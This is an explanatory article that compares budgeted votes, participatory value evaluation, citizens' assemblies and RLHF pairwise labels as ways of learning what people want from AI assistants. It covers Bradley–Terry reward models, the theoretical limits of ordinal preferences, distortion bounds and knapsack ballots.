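# Budgeted votes, citizens' assemblies and pairwise labels as ways to learn what people want from AI

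## What each method asks people to do

Developers of an AI assistant have to decide how it should behave, including on questions where people disagree. They usually consult people by hiring annotators to score each of a model's answers or pick the better of two. They then train the model towards the answers that the annotators favoured.

Governments have used other methods to learn what residents value. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend a fixed public budget. In a participatory value evaluation (PVE), people take an online survey in which they choose a set of policies under a public constraint and explain their choices. Researchers then use a statistical model to infer what participants value. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, demographically balanced group that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Most experience with these three methods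 comes from public policy, so judgements about how well they would work for AI behaviour are largely inference.

### One question, five kinds of answer

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that a friend, whom she names, takes two medicines and has become very drowsy. She asks whether the doses are dangerous. The assistant can help by stating the safe range. It can be cautious and send her to a pharmacist. Or it can protect the friend's privacy and decline to discuss a named person's health. The developer would like to know how people balance these aims. (The case is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

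In a rating task, a participant sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a sample scale from 1, for an incorrect or unhelpful answer, to 5, for a correct, clear and notably helpful one. An answer that states the safe range and adds a warning might get a 4. The participant doesn't see a more private version of the answer, so we can't tell from her 4 how much help she would give up for privacy.

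For a pairwise label, she sees two answers side by side. Answer A gives the safe range. Answer B declines to discuss the friend and gives the number of a poisons helpline. She picks A. On some screens she can also mark how strongly she prefers it, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Her label is ordinal, which means it records which answer she thinks is better. Cardinal information would also record by how much. The label doesn't show whether she disliked B because it was cautious or because it wouldn't discuss the friend.

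A knapsack ballot looks quite different, because the participant chooses among projects with prices. Say the developer has $10 million to spend on this kind of conversation:

| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Clinicians check the assistant's health answers | $6 million |
| Health chats stay on the user's own device | $5 million |
| Retraining to reduce needless refusals | $4 million |
| Handover to a human helpline | $3 million |
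| Automatic deletion of chats after 30 days | $1 million |

She may vote for any set of projects whose total cost stays within the budget. Clinicians and retraining would use all of it. Clinicians and on-device chats would cost $11 million, so the voting page rejects that pair. The more common K-approval ballot would let her vote for up to K projects, whatever they cost. With K set at two, she could choose the $11 million pair without noticing that it exceeds the budget.

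The constraint in a PVE can be something other than money, such as a cap of 5% on the share of harmless requests an assistant blocks. The participant might see three possible rules for the assistant, with the developer's estimate of what each would do. Refusing to discuss any named person's health would block 3% of harmless requests and prevent 400 disclosures of private facts a month. Sending every question about doses to a pharmacist would block 4% and prevent 50 dangerous answers. Asking first whom the question concerns would block 1% and prevent 100 disclosures. She can't choose both of the first two rules, but she can combine either with the third, or recommend no new rule at all. Her final selection is called her portfolio, and she then writes down her reasons for it.

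A citizens' assembly starts without a list of options. Forty people chosen by lot might spend several weekends with a pharmacist, a privacy lawyer, an engineer and someone whose relative took an overdose. They could end by recommending a conditional rule that none of the earlier screens offered: the assistant should discuss a third person's doses when there are signs of an emergency, but should not keep that person's name.

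### From labels to a training signal

Developers use ratings and pairwise labels to train the assistant towards answers people favour, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts how often one option beats another into a difference in score. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement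 Learning* (2026).

When several annotators judge the same pair, someone also has to combine their verdicts, by majority rule or in some other way. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) treats this as a separate step between the labelling and the reward model. It is the step most like an election, and it is easy to overlook.

The woman's click on answer A has only a small influence on the reward model, because a great many other clicks also shape it. But that influence extends well beyond her prompt, since the model also scores answers that no annotator saw.

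Lambert says developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. They can also turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, as was done with the UltraFeedback dataset. Developers tend to discard the grades in graded comparisons too. Anthropic's early work asked people to rate their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

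RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. They also train it on worked examples of following instructions, and on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Many teams use labels from AI judges alongside or instead of human ones, and Lambert notes that the balance in the latest models is not public. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the model directly on the labels without a reward model.

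### Where the participatory methods come from

Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023), though others date it to 1988. The first version made little use of ballots. The Local Government Association, which represents British councils, describes a yearly cycle with nine months of debate. Neighbourhood assemblies discussed spending in the city's 16 districts, thematic assemblies met alongside them, and delegates coordinated the process in a citywide budget council. According to Rey and Maly, the early Brazilian processes typically had no voting stage because the list of projects took shape over a series of meetings. More than 2,700 governments have since run some version, according to the World Resources Institute's case study *Porto Alegre*, though Porto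 Alegre's own leaders later suspended theirs.

Most programmes today follow four steps. Residents propose projects at public meetings. The municipality draws up a shortlist of feasible ones, and officials or the proposers estimate the cost of each. Residents vote. The municipality then reports on what it has built.

The vote is usually by K-approval. Officials rank the projects by number of votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing this with the knapsack ballot, so that each voter works within the same budget limit as the city. Boston used it as the official ballot in a youth vote in 2016. Reykjavik had used an equivalent ballot since 2012, and Madrid adopted a "shopping cart" version in 2016 for a budget of roughly €40 million. The count is not much more complicated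 than under K-approval. In the procedure in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), officials fund projects in descending order of score and skip any that would exceed the remaining budget.

Voters mark individual projects because ranking whole budgets would be impractical. The number of possible budgets grows exponentially with the number of projects, and Warsaw's 2023 vote had 138 projects.

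Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their colleagues developed Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE) in the late 2010s because they were dissatisfied with cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts value a public project by what the people affected would pay for it from their own income. Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019), in *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, object that a person's choices as a consumer may differ from what the same person wants as a citizen. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment described in TU Delft's *PVE as a policy evaluation instrument*, in which people tended to choose the fastest route when they answered as drivers and the safest when they answered for the government. The Delft work did not involve AI, but an annotator could plausibly show the same split between the answer she would like to receive and the answer she thinks an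 assistant ought to give everyone.

The first participatory value evaluation (PVE) concerned flood protection on the river Waal. Respondents had €700 million to allocate, and at each of four places they chose between strengthening the dikes and a more expensive scheme that also gave the river room to flood safely and benefited wildlife and recreation. They could spend what was left on six other projects. A second version let respondents raise or lower taxes to change the budget. The survey allowed people to hand their decision to someone else, such as an expert, and about a fifth of the 2,900 participants did so.

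A far larger PVE followed in the spring of 2020, when the Dutch government was weighing which lockdown rules to relax. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, gave participants eight options, from allowing visits to nursing homes to reopening restaurants. For each option, the screen showed the expected effect on deaths, lasting injuries, household incomes and pressure on the healthcare system. Participants could not recommend a combination of options that raised that pressure by more than 50%. The researchers varied the figures from person to person. Some people read that reopening the contact professions would mean 200 extra deaths among the over-70s, while others read 400, 600 or 1,000. The researchers needed this variation to work out how much the deaths, as opposed to the reopening itself, weighed in people's choices.

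Citizens' assemblies grew out of methods developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center started citizens' juries in the United States in 1971, Peter Dienel developed the "planning cell" in Germany in the same decade, and James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study for the OECD, Chwalisz found 289 processes up to October 2019 that met three conditions. Participants deliberated for at least one full day, organisers chose them by lottery (sortition), usually with demographic quotas, and a public authority commissioned the process and agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. Chwalisz advises at least four full days in person for good results.

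Citizens' assemblies follow a fairly standard sequence, which the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview* outlines. Members first agree on the values that will guide them and hear from experts and interested groups. They then weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators and look for common ground. They draft recommendations in their own words, and the authority answers each one with reasons.

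An assembly need not have a budget, and many deal with subjects, such as abortion, where money is not the issue. Assemblies are still comparable to budgeted votes because their members deliberate over trade-offs. Chwalisz's definition of deliberation includes weighing trade-offs using shared criteria. An organiser can also give an assembly a budget, as Melbourne's council did in 2014 when it opened a ten-year, $5 billion financial plan to what newDemocracy's *City of Melbourne People's Panel* (2014) calls a descriptively representative random sample of citizens. The 43 members met over six weekends, and the council accepted nearly all of their recommendations, as Reece reported in *Experiment pays off* for *The Age*.

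### Who is asked, in what form, and after what preparation

Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, lists the Melbourne panel as the city's first experience of participatory budgeting. That description is reasonable, and it shows how loosely the names of these methods fit. Each method combines three choices that an organiser could make separately.

| Method | Who usually takes part | Form of the answer | Learning and discussion beforehand |
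|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or pairwise label | Paid annotators | A score, or the better of two answers | Written instructions |
| Knapsack ballot | Residents who choose to vote | A set of projects within the budget | Public meetings, for those who attend |
| PVE | A survey panel, volunteers or both | A portfolio with written reasons | Information on screen, no discussion |
| Citizens' assembly | People drawn by lottery | Recommendations in the members' own words | Days of evidence and discussion |

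A method can combine cells from different rows of the table. For example, a developer could draw annotators by lottery, or an assembly could end its last weekend by filling in knapsack ballots. The Dutch lockdown study gave the same survey to 3,358 people from a panel drawn to match the population by age and gender, and to 26,293 people who came through an open invitation. The average portfolio added 28% to the pressure on healthcare among the panel and 32% among the volunteers.

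AI developers have also begun to mix these choices. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The group was much broader than a typical annotation workforce, but participants still compared answers and did not deliberate together. One limitation OpenAI lists is that people judged each difference in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles.

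If an assembly and a group of annotators reach different conclusions about the drowsy friend, the cause could be the people, the format or the assembly's weekends with the pharmacist. To find out which, researchers would need a study that changes one of these and keeps the others fixed.

### Four tests

One way to compare the methods is by trade-off awareness: whether people see what they must give up, and whether their answers record it. Economists call what is given up the opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of spending $6 million on clinicians is whatever else that money would have bought. A budget on the screen makes this hard to miss, but it covers only the trade-offs the organiser chose to include. For example, the knapsack ballot above does not count embarrassment to the friend against the budget.

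Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If many people change their answers, a single round contains a lot of noise. High stability doesn't prove that the answers are good, since someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent. A change of mind after an assembly has heard new evidence, which organisers hope for, also differs from a change between two identical surveys.

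Representativeness is how closely the people who answer match the population whose values are at issue. Age and gender quotas help, but they don't guarantee a match on opinions or willingness to take part. Highly educated people were over-represented in the open Dutch survey.

The remaining test is susceptibility to framing, where wording, order or presentation changes people's answers even though the options stay the same. The Dutch researchers shuffled the eight options, which reduces the effect of order and may have been meant to. They also told participants that a rise in pressure of 26% to 40% would leave the healthcare system "overstretched". This is useful information but also a frame, and participants would have had trouble separating the two. In an assembly, the choice of experts and the wording of the opening question can also frame people's answers.

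All four tests apply to the answers people give, and Rey and Maly warn against assuming that a ballot matches the voter's actual views. Voters may vote tactically, and even honest ones may be unable to fit their views into the format.

### What the participants are for

How much each test matters depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and AI companies seldom state these roles openly.

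Annotators can be asked to apply the designers' views to more cases than the designers have time for, in which case a designer who disagrees with a label may overrule it. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, comes close to this. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgements.

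Annotators can instead provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, so a designer who ignores their labels loses information. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work, in which crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and the company did not filter them by agreement.

Annotators can also hold authority. On this view, they act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. A single annotator has no such authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decision.

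Representativeness means something different in each role. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, there is no reason to demand a representative pool, and the best annotators are those who think most like the designers. If they supply evidence about community opinion, a representative sample is the ordinary way to measure it, as in polling. If they supply evidence about facts such as harm, a wide range of relevant experience matters more than matching the census, because people in some situations notice harms that others miss. If they have the authority to decide, being representative is part of what entitles them to it, so a company cannot claim public authority for a panel after removing the people who disagreed with the company. Coyne also cautions against using agreement between annotators as a check on quality when they stand for a population, since a divided public should produce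 divided labels.

The participatory methods can also play more than one of these roles. A city that binds itself to fund the winning projects gives participants authority. The Dutch PVE served as evidence, because it informed ministers who remained free to decide otherwise. OpenAI reviewed the proposals from its 1,000 participants internally, adopting some and setting others aside, so its exercise was also closer to evidence than to authority.

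Coyne advises splitting a question up and matching each part to a role. In the case of the drowsy friend, whether the stated dose is correct is a factual question, which pharmacists can judge better than a cross-section of the public. Whether people regard discussing a friend's medicines as a breach of confidence is a question about community norms, which a representative survey could answer. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about how much privacy to give up for how much safety, and no independent standard settles the matter. Coyne thinks the developer can either make that decision itself and take responsibility, or hand it to a body with the standing to make it.

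## What pairwise labels leave out, in theory

RLHF needs a measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to another, because improving some answers often means giving up improvements to others. Pairwise labels don't record this strength, so RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate it from how consistently people choose one answer over the other.

### From win rates to scores

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks A is

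P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. We invert the formula to get scores from labels. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the gap r(A) − r(B) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). An answer that wins 75% of the time is 1.1 points ahead, one that wins 90% is 2.2 points ahead, and one that wins 99% is 4.6 points ahead.

The idea is that people waver when two options are close and choose consistently when they are far apart. This is sensible for tasks like judging which of two parcels is heavier, but it works badly when a difference is obvious and trivial. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two pairs of answers in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The first pair differs only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks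 the better answer in each pair, so both win rates are close to 100% and the formula gives both improvements the same weight. For the woman with the drowsy friend, correcting a misspelt "pharmacist" could count for as much as correcting a tenfold error in the dose.

A more mundane problem is that most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would prefer one option to the other. Taken literally, a single label is a win rate of 100%, which implies an infinite gap between the two options.

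*ResponseRank* (2025) describes how ordinary RLHF can still pick up some strength of preference in practice. Developers train the reward model to predict choice probabilities over a whole dataset, so it can pool similar cases, and regularisation stops the reward gaps from growing without limit. For example, if annotators split evenly over blunt answers across thousands of prompts, the model can learn a small gap for bluntness. But the pooled data still only show how often annotators chose an answer, so pooling doesn't help with the spelling mistake.

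Asking annotators for grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" should help more. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), such grades carry substantially more signal than binary labels, but most current methods convert them into margins that researchers chose by intuition. The paper instead proposes a standard statistical model for ordered categories, which predicted the grade on new data to within one level about 85% of the time. But a grade still doesn't stand for a fixed amount of improvement. Whitfill and Slocum point out that 5 on a five-point scale doesn't mean five times as good as 1, and "much better" may be worth far less in an answer about a recipe than in one about a dose.

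### One large gain against two small ones

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one, an improvement the developer values at 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which the developer values at 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three labels, even though Model A is better by 100 to 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal labels will pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every possible set of candidate models. A larger dataset of such labels doesn't remove this limit.

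The proof uses two models whose answers differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second, so they prefer different models. Their labels are identical, however many they provide. An algorithm that sees only the labels must give both developers the same model, so one developer gets the model they like less.

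The theorem assumes that the preferences belong to a single person, whom Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer, so it doesn't cover disagreement between people. This person can compare any two models, and her preferences are transitive and continuous. They also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which she prefers. Given these axioms, a model's value is a sum of the values of its answers across prompts. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no noise, so there are no varying win rates to learn from.

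The argument also assumes that training involves trade-offs between prompts. If one model could give the best answer to every prompt, complete ordinal labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum checked for such trade-offs by following 100 prompts through a run of direct preference optimisation. The model's average fit to the labels improved, but its fit got worse on 27% of the prompts.

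The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training picks the wrong model, or how much worse that model is. If important improvements are about as common as trivial ones in each candidate model, counting wins will usually work. The danger is greatest when a few prompts matter enormously, as in medicine. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer. They prove that training always finds the most preferred model if there is enough of this data and value is proportional to money. They also collected a dataset of this kind, CardinalPrefs, and found that training on it helped most with the prompts people considered important.

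### When one person has several priorities

Putting a price on each improvement still assumes that a person's values fit on one scale and that we can add them up case by case. Researchers seldom argue for this assumption. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing complex values to binary choices.

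In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) work out what pairwise labels can miss when one person judges a decision rule by several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting her family and treating groups fairly. They call this internal pluralism. A decision rule is anything that turns cases into decisions, including a language model that turns prompts into answers. In their model, the person ranks whole rules on each priority, and each priority has a weight. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the better decision on a given priority in one case never depends on the other cases, and the person always has a decisive answer.

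Pairwise labels can fail to capture a preference for fairness. Suppose a rule must allocate two equally useful goods, one after the other, between Ana and Ben. An egalitarian wants them to have one each, so she would give the first to whoever won't get the second. If we ask her who should get the first without telling her who will get the second, her reasons for choosing Ana and for choosing Ben cancel out, and her egalitarianism has no effect on her answer.

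Now suppose Ana is her relative, and she puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on helping her family. Only the family priority affects her labels, so she picks Ana both times. An algorithm that fits the Bradley–Terry model to these labels would give Ana everything. On Flanigan and Si's scale, that outcome is worth 0.1 to her, while one good each is worth 0.95. More labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone who cared only about family would give the same labels.

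Proportionality can mislead an algorithm in a different way. If the labeller thinks Ana should get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%, the best available outcome is again one each. But she thinks giving Ben both goods is slightly worse than giving Ana both, so she cares slightly more about avoiding it and leans towards Ana for each good. Her labels do carry information about proportionality this time, but the algorithm wrongly treats it as a wish to favour Ana.

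Equal treatment has the same structure and is probably the easiest of these priorities to apply to AI. Someone may want an assistant to answer a question about doses the same way whether a man or a woman asks it. An annotator can't express that preference by choosing between two answers to one person's question. Flanigan and Si's examples are simple allocation problems, but they argue that the results matter wherever people use pairwise comparisons as evidence about values, including for language models.

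The cancellation depends on how people handle the missing information. Flanigan and Si assume that the egalitarian treats every possible pattern of other decisions equally. A real annotator might instead picture a typical pattern. If she assumed that Ben usually does well, she would pick Ana out of fairness. Her label would then reflect her egalitarianism, but the algorithm could not determine what she had assumed.

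### Forced choices and "undecided"

Priorities can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si cite an interview study in which a participant had to choose between two kidney patients. One would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and the other would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the study's 20 interviews.

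Their model tallies the evidence for each option separately. When both tallies are low, the person is indifferent, as she might be if a runaway trolley had to hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. When both are high and similar, she is in conflict, as she might be if the trolley had to hit either her mother or 1,000 strangers. If she is forced to choose, either state produces the same kind of label as a clear preference would.

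There is some evidence that undecided people don't pick at random when they have to choose. Random picks would add noise but do little other harm. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) put 15 questions about kidney patients to two groups. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", and they did so in 275 of their 930 answers. They gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the less popular. Splitting the coin flips evenly would give the popular patients 77% of the total. The 60 people in the other group had to choose, and they gave the popular patients 83% of their votes. The groups were small and contained different people, but the gap suggests that people who would rather not decide lean towards one side when they have to.

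Flanigan and Si simulated how such leanings affect an algorithm that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Their artificial respondents chose between candidates with five features. When undecided, some respondents chose at random, some followed their most important relevant priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The algorithm's estimates of the respondents' priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its average decision was good, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, but its worst decisions lost 17% to 39%. These results could be acceptable to a developer who cares about typical performance, but probably not to one worried about rare medical emergencies.

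Letting people answer "undecided" avoids the distortion and provides more information. An undecided answer shows that a person finds the two options nearly equal, which helps estimate how she trades off, for instance, years of life against dependents, whereas a decisive answer shows only which option she favors. In simulations with moderate indecision, the algorithm that used these answers got its error below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices, even though the forced-choice respondents behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34. It made almost no difference whether respondents distinguished conflict from indifference.

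Real people may not do as well as the artificial respondents, who never clicked "undecided" to save effort. The algorithm also chose each question to be as informative as possible, which ordinary labelling doesn't do. In the simulations with the most indecision, the idealised forced choices did better. The "undecided" button also doesn't help with equality between Ana and Ben, because a single case still doesn't show the whole pattern. For that, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

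### Many people who disagree

When developers collect labels from many people, a natural goal is to maximize those people's average utility, meaning the value they get from the AI's answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far short of this goal a method can fall. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method reaches. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 2 could give users only half of it.

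In this model, each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model. A number β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 4.6, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time.

With one person and unlimited repeated labels, this noise would help, since the formula could recover her utilities. The formula fails with many people, which we can show by putting numbers on the kind of population Gölz and colleagues use in their proof. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority choose the special answer 99% of the time, but the majority choose against it only 61% of the time because their preference is weak. The special answer therefore wins about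 half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. No algorithm can identify the special answer from the win rates, though its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but their choice probability is only a little over four times as far from 50%. A choice probability can't go above 100%, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

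If each user labels one pair, it follows that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is roughly β/2 for large β, and 2.34 at β = 4.6. Even with unlimited users, it doesn't fall. If each user labels several pairs, an elaborate method might identify the minority from patterns in each person's labels, but the bound still applies to RLHF.

One existing method achieves the bound. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does worse, and how much worse depends on whether developers limit how far training can move the model from the original:

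| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one label per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result arises because a single reward model can't fit the win rates of a divided population exactly. It fits the pairs annotators saw often and is less accurate on rare ones. If the limit then forces the trained model to choose between two answers annotators seldom compared, it can choose the much worse one. This requires the labelled pairs to differ greatly from the answers the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. When developers select the pairs so that certain answers tend to appear together, there may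 be no bound.

Distortion gets worse as people choose more consistently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly consistent choices show only how people rank the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another. The spelling mistake and the medical error are an example of this within one person.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, notes that comparisons can't identify exactly which answer has the highest welfare, but a model trained on them may still come close. Gölz and colleagues call a worst-case distortion of 2.34 "quite reasonable", and distortion may be lower in real populations than in the ones used in the proofs. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. With Nash learning,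 which served everyone the same mix, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28. Their own method, which tailors the mix to overlapping groups of users, reduced it to 1.08. In theory, their method's distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite. Coffee is a much easier subject than privacy, though, so these results may not carry over to harder questions.

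These bounds also assume that a value of 1 counts the same for each person and that the average is what matters, though the average can be high even when some people are treated badly.

### Comparing whole outcomes

Perhaps the problem is what people are asked to compare. Someone who can't say who should get the first good can easily say that giving each person one is better than giving Ana two. That answer is still ordinal, but it compares whole distributions. Such comparisons can also reveal exchange rates between the things a person cares about, since every option combines several of them.

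Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, studied what people want from heart transplant policy in the United States. Earlier studies had typically asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, because people should say what they want the system to achieve and let an algorithm decide who gets each heart. Their participants compared two sets of results for the whole system. In one example, option B added 0.7 years of life per donor heart and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but lowered the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients by 5.5 percentage points. Participants could pick either option or answer "too close to call".

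The researchers assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of six outcomes. After each answer, the algorithm ruled out weights that didn't fit and chose another pair. The 26 participants needed an average of 39.8 comparisons (range 17 to 74). They gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28). Transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups got about 0.1 each.

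The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. On records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility that an allocator with perfect foresight could have reached, compared with 66% for current US policy.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on asking people about trade-offs. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain reached 92%. The elicited weights made more difference to who benefited. Under the trained policy, 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients received a transplant, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule. The 95% is based on the participants' own weights. They were a small group from academic communities, and another group might score the policies differently.

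The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding questions that were too close to call. That is decent, but the errors could come from noise or from values that a weighted sum doesn't capture. For example, someone who thinks no group's transplant rate should fall below a minimum doesn't make trade-offs at a fixed rate. Zilberstein and colleagues show that dropping the weighted sum altogether could make the amount of information needed grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. They also used language models to predict answers from participants' written explanations, but none did better than the weighted sum.

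Comparing whole outcomes addresses the problem of Ana and Ben, at least when the designers listed the relevant pattern as an outcome. It doesn't settle how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Each participant's weights add up to 1, so the average gives the same weight to someone who cares intensely about the result as to someone who barely cares.

The method also needs forecasts. Zilberstein and colleagues had a simulator based on transplant records going back to 1987. A developer would need comparable estimates of how many dangerous doses, needless refusals and disclosures of private information each version of an assistant would produce. Without them, annotators would have to judge whole models from experience. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that choosing between GPT-4o and Grok 3 this way could take one person weeks.

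## What a budget constraint adds, in theory

Suppose a developer has 6 units of money to spend on improving an assistant. Improvement A costs 6 and is worth 10 to everyone. Improvements B and C cost 3 each and are worth 7 each.

Annotators who compare the improvements two at a time will always choose A over B and A over C. The developer then spends the whole budget on A, although B and C together would have cost the same and been worth 14. This happens even though the annotators all agree and every label is correct, because a label for A over B doesn't show what else the money could buy.

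Goel and colleagues use a very similar example against K-approval. If each person has one vote, everyone votes for A. With two votes each, everyone votes for A and either B or C, so A still comes first and takes the whole budget.

Asking about value for money would fix this, since B and C each give about 2.3 units of value per unit of cost and A gives only 1.7. A knapsack ballot would also fix it, because B and C are the best set that fits the budget. An ordinary pairwise label would work too if the annotator compares whole ways of spending the budget, which here means comparing A with B and C together.

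Value for money can mislead when projects are all-or-nothing. Suppose the only options are A and a small improvement D, which costs 1 and is worth 3. D gives more value per unit of cost than A, but a developer who buys D first can no longer afford A and ends up with a value of 3 instead of 10.

### The knapsack problem

The general version of this puzzle is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker deciding what to pack. There are m projects. Project j has cost c_j and value v_j, and the budget is B. The task is to choose the set S of projects that will

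maximise Σ v_j (summed over the projects in S), subject to Σ c_j ≤ B

A voter with a knapsack ballot solves this problem using her own values. A city or a developer wants to solve it using the sum of everyone's values, but it sees only the ballots.

The formula assumes that values add up, so that B is worth 7 whether or not C goes ahead.

### When an honest ballot is the best ballot

A voter who knows the budget might still gain by misreporting what she wants. For example, she might leave out a favourite that is sure to win and spend that money on her ballot on something else. Goel and colleagues prove that under certain conditions she can't gain this way.

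In their main model, voters can fund part of a project, everyone allocates the full budget, and officials count votes dollar by dollar. Take a budget of $10 and three voters:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | $4 | $5 | $1 |
| Second voter | $3 | $5 | $2 |
| Third voter | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Result | $3 | $5 | $2 |

The first dollar of project 3 has three votes, because all three voters gave that project at least $1. Its second dollar has two votes and its third has one. Officials fund the ten dollars with the most votes.

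The proof assumes that a voter's satisfaction is the number of dollars in the result that match her ideal budget, which Goel and colleagues call overlap utility. Suppose her ballot includes a dollar she doesn't want in place of one she does. Switching back takes one vote from the unwanted dollar and gives one to the wanted dollar. This changes at most one dollar in the result, and never to her disadvantage, so her honest ballot is at least as good for her as any other. Honest ballots also give the highest total satisfaction, because each vote for a funded dollar adds exactly one unit to that total.

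This is a strong assumption. In the opening example, it implies that a person who votes for B and C would get no satisfaction from A, although A is worth 10 to her. Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, object that a voter usually gets some value from projects that didn't fit on her ballot. They also point out that overlap utility derives her preferences from her vote, although we normally think of her vote as coming from her preferences.

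Goel and colleagues have a weaker result for voters who value some projects more than others. If a voter knows what would win without her, she has a best ballot that, whenever it includes a dollar of spending, also includes every already-winning dollar she likes at least as much. She may still do better by leaving out a favourite that has no chance of winning. K-approval doesn't guarantee even this, because it limits the number of projects a voter can choose, while the city's limit is on total spending.

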